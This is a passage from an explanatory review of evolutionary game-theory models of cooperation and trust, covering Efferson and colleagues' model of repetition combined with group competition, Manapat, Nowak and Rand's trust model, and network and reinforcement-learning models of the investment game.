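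Boyd and his colleagues' explanation would be weaker if people sent as much to outsiders as to members of their own group, or if punishment in small societies were rare or ineffective. Guala argued that uncoordinated costly punishment is rare in such societies. *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* compares the two motives among the Teop, a small-scale society in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea. Its finding suggests that reputation can produce much of the cooperation that Boyd and his colleagues attributed to punishment, at least where people know one another.

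### Repetition and group competition together

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that repeated dealings and group competition can reliably produce cooperation together, but that neither does so alone. The finding about group competition is a concession by co-author Ernst Fehr, who had been defending strong reciprocity for two decades.

Their model uses a variant of the investment game. Both players receive an endowment of 1 in each round. The first mover sends any part of hers, and the second mover receives double that amount. He can then send any part of his own endowment, and she receives double what he sends. Both transfers therefore create wealth, whereas in the investment game only the first does.

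Each agent inherits an opening transfer and a rule for answering the partner's last transfer. The rules differ in how they treat stingy and generous partners:

| Type of reciprocity | Answer to a transfer of 0 | Answer to a transfer of 1 | Where two such players end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | Wherever they began |
| Escalating | 0.2 | 1 | Both give everything |
| De-escalating | 0 | 0.8 | Both give nothing |
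| Ambiguous | 0.2 | 0.8 | Both give half |

The numbers are examples, and responses to transfers between 0 and 1 lie on a straight line between the two shown. Ambiguous reciprocity means giving more than a stingy partner gave and less than a generous partner gave. Most earlier models of reciprocal altruism left it out, often because they allowed players only to help or refuse.

Efferson and colleagues found that when agents could not be ambiguous, repeated dealings led to lasting cooperation under a wide range of conditions. When agents could be ambiguous, cooperation appeared and then always collapsed. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made almost no difference.

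The collapse begins while everyone is cooperating. Suppose that all players are escalators who give everything, so each finishes a round with 2. It makes no difference to their earnings how they would treat a stingy partner, because they never meet one. Selection therefore hardly acts on that part of the rule, and it drifts. Now a player appears who settles at 0.9. He keeps an extra 0.1, and what he loses depends on his partner's rule:

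- A partner who would answer 0 with 0.2 now sends 0.92. He receives 0.16 less after doubling, so holding back costs him 0.06.
- A partner who would answer 0 with 0.6 now sends 0.96. He receives only 0.08 less, so holding back gains him 0.02.

If the population drifts towards the more lenient rule, players who hold back can invade. Ambiguous players spread first, and de-escalating players then replace them. The resulting population sends little and returns less than it receives.

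This result challenges Delton and colleagues more seriously than Zefferman's does. Delton and colleagues assumed that lasting partners would cooperate, and their agents could only play tit for tat or refuse. If repeated dealings don't produce cooperation between lasting partners, a stranger has no valuable relationship to protect. But in the model, a pair that begins a series of games continues to the end, whereas a real investor can leave a partner who holds back and look for a better one.

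Group competition failed for different reasons. Selection within groups and migration between them made the groups similar, and cooperative groups often competed against other cooperative groups. In the simulations, competition alone supported cooperation only when eight rather than sixteen of the 24 people in each group migrated every generation, the richer group was very likely to win a conflict, and people moved before they played. Moving first kept people's gains in the group that had produced them until it had to fight.

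When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated dealings with competition between groups, cooperation within groups evolved under many more conditions. Repeated dealings allowed a group of escalating reciprocators to become rich, and competition removed groups in which ambiguous players had begun to spread. Differences between groups made up only 4% to 7% of the total variation in strategies, but that was enough because competition only had to preserve existing cooperation.

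The agents treated outsiders differently, opening with small transfers and returning less than they received, although they were not completely selfish. Efferson and colleagues then ran a one-shot version of the game among the Ngenika and Perepka, two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, pairing some people with a member of their own group and others with a member of the other group. The odds that a first mover would send more were about six times as high when the partner was from the same group. Second movers tended to send back more than they received if their partner was from their own group, and less if not.

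Only the combined model reliably predicted this pattern. Evolved tendencies are one possible cause, but people may have learned from experience, or from their parents, that members of the other group don't repay. The experiment covered only one pair of groups, and Efferson and colleagues suggest testing how widely the pattern holds.

The combined model predicts both sending and returning, but only among people who see each other as members of the same group. The students in Minnesota fit this condition because they attended the same university. The adults whom Kovacs and colleagues recruited online in six countries are harder to explain, since they sent 60% of their money to people they knew nothing about. Perhaps living in the same country or taking the same survey was enough to make them feel like one group. But if almost any shared label counts, the model is much less useful for predicting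 when strangers will cooperate.

### Models of the investment game itself

In most of these models, players help each other in the same way. *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013) models the investment game directly, with separate investors and trustees. Every encounter is one-shot, but an investor sometimes learns what share a trustee returns before investing.

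The logic resembles that of indirect reciprocity. Suppose that the investor has one unit to send, that the money is worth three times as much to the trustee, and that she knows his record with probability q. If he returns just over a third, every investor can profit from him, and he keeps nearly 2 units each time. If he returns nothing, he keeps all 3, but only when an investor doesn't know his record and trusts him anyway. When all uninformed investors are trusting, honesty pays if

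2 > 3 × (1 − q),

which means that q must be above one third. Selection then favours trustees who return slightly more than the break-even share. Once most trustees do so, an investor who knows nothing about her partner also gains by sending money. Trustees cannot tell which investors are informed, so they return money to all of them.

If q is lower, trust may never settle. Suppose that q is one quarter:

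1. When uninformed investors are trusting, a cheat earns 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 on average and an honest trustee earns 2, so cheats spread.
2. Uninformed investors start to lose money, and those who keep it do better. Trust declines.
3. Cheats now earn nothing, because nobody invests in them blindly. Honest trustees still earn 2 from the quarter of investors who know them, so honesty recovers.
4. Sending money to a stranger becomes profitable again, and trust returns.

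Manapat and colleagues found such cycles, with trustworthiness rising before trust. Prosocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013), a summary of the work by one of the researchers, suggests that the average can look stable while individuals keep changing. It also argues that online markets need enough information about sellers to stay above the range in which trust rises and falls.

In this simple version, trustees take nearly all the profit, since they need to return only a little more than a third. Investors could get more by refusing to deal with anyone who offers less than half. Manapat and colleagues found that such demands improve investors' outcomes but cannot last. While the others make these demands, a single investor gains by accepting any profitable offer, so investors who make them die out.

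Competition between trustees solves this problem. If an investor can choose between two trustees and knows that one returns 40% and the other 45%, she picks the second. The first then has to offer more to attract investment. Manapat and colleagues show that such competition can raise returns to an equal split or higher. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* treats partner choice as one of three broad explanations for cooperation, along with repetition and population structure.

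The model accounts for both sending and returning in anonymous encounters without assuming competition between groups or mistakes about who will meet again. It does assume that people behave the same way in the laboratory as outside it. Trustees who could tell that an investor had no information about them would do better to cheat, and trustees in the investment game can tell. Trustees in Shanghai did adjust their behaviour, repaying far more often when investors could see their record. The model must therefore assume, like the mismatch hypothesis, that people adjust only partly to anonymity.

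The size of the returns also tests the model. Without competition between trustees, the model predicts that they return slightly more than the break-even share. The pooled average of 37% is slightly above one third, the break-even share when the experimenter triples the money. But the break-even share is higher when the experimenter doubles the money, so trustees should then return a larger share, and Johnson and Mislin found that they return a smaller one. Trustees may follow a habit suited to their usual dealings rather than recalculate for each game. In that case, the closeness of 37% to one third would be partly a coincidence.

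Later researchers have modeled social networks, and agents who learn instead of evolving. *The Dynamics of Trust* (2026) describes a 2020 study that compared several kinds of network and found that network structure generally had little influence on the evolution of trust. Stable trust or trustworthiness emerged only under specific conditions, such as when a few people in the network have very many contacts and payoffs are not averaged over those contacts.

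Other models use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an agent estimates the payoff of each action and updates its estimates after every round. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that such agents can develop trust in the investment game without reputation, punishment or any other added mechanism. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026) studies learning investors and trustees whose choices change their shared environment. The state of the environment could promote trust when agents perceived it and used it in their decisions, but it could speed up the loss of trust when it changed their payoffs, especially when returns were high.

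These learning agents play many rounds, and trustees in the 2026 model give some weight to future earnings. A trustee who learns that cheating now reduces later investment has a selfish reason to return money. The simulations therefore show how people could learn to trust in lasting markets, and perhaps how they acquire the habits they bring to a laboratory. To explain the investment game, the simulations would also have to show that agents trained this way keep returning money once there are no future rounds.
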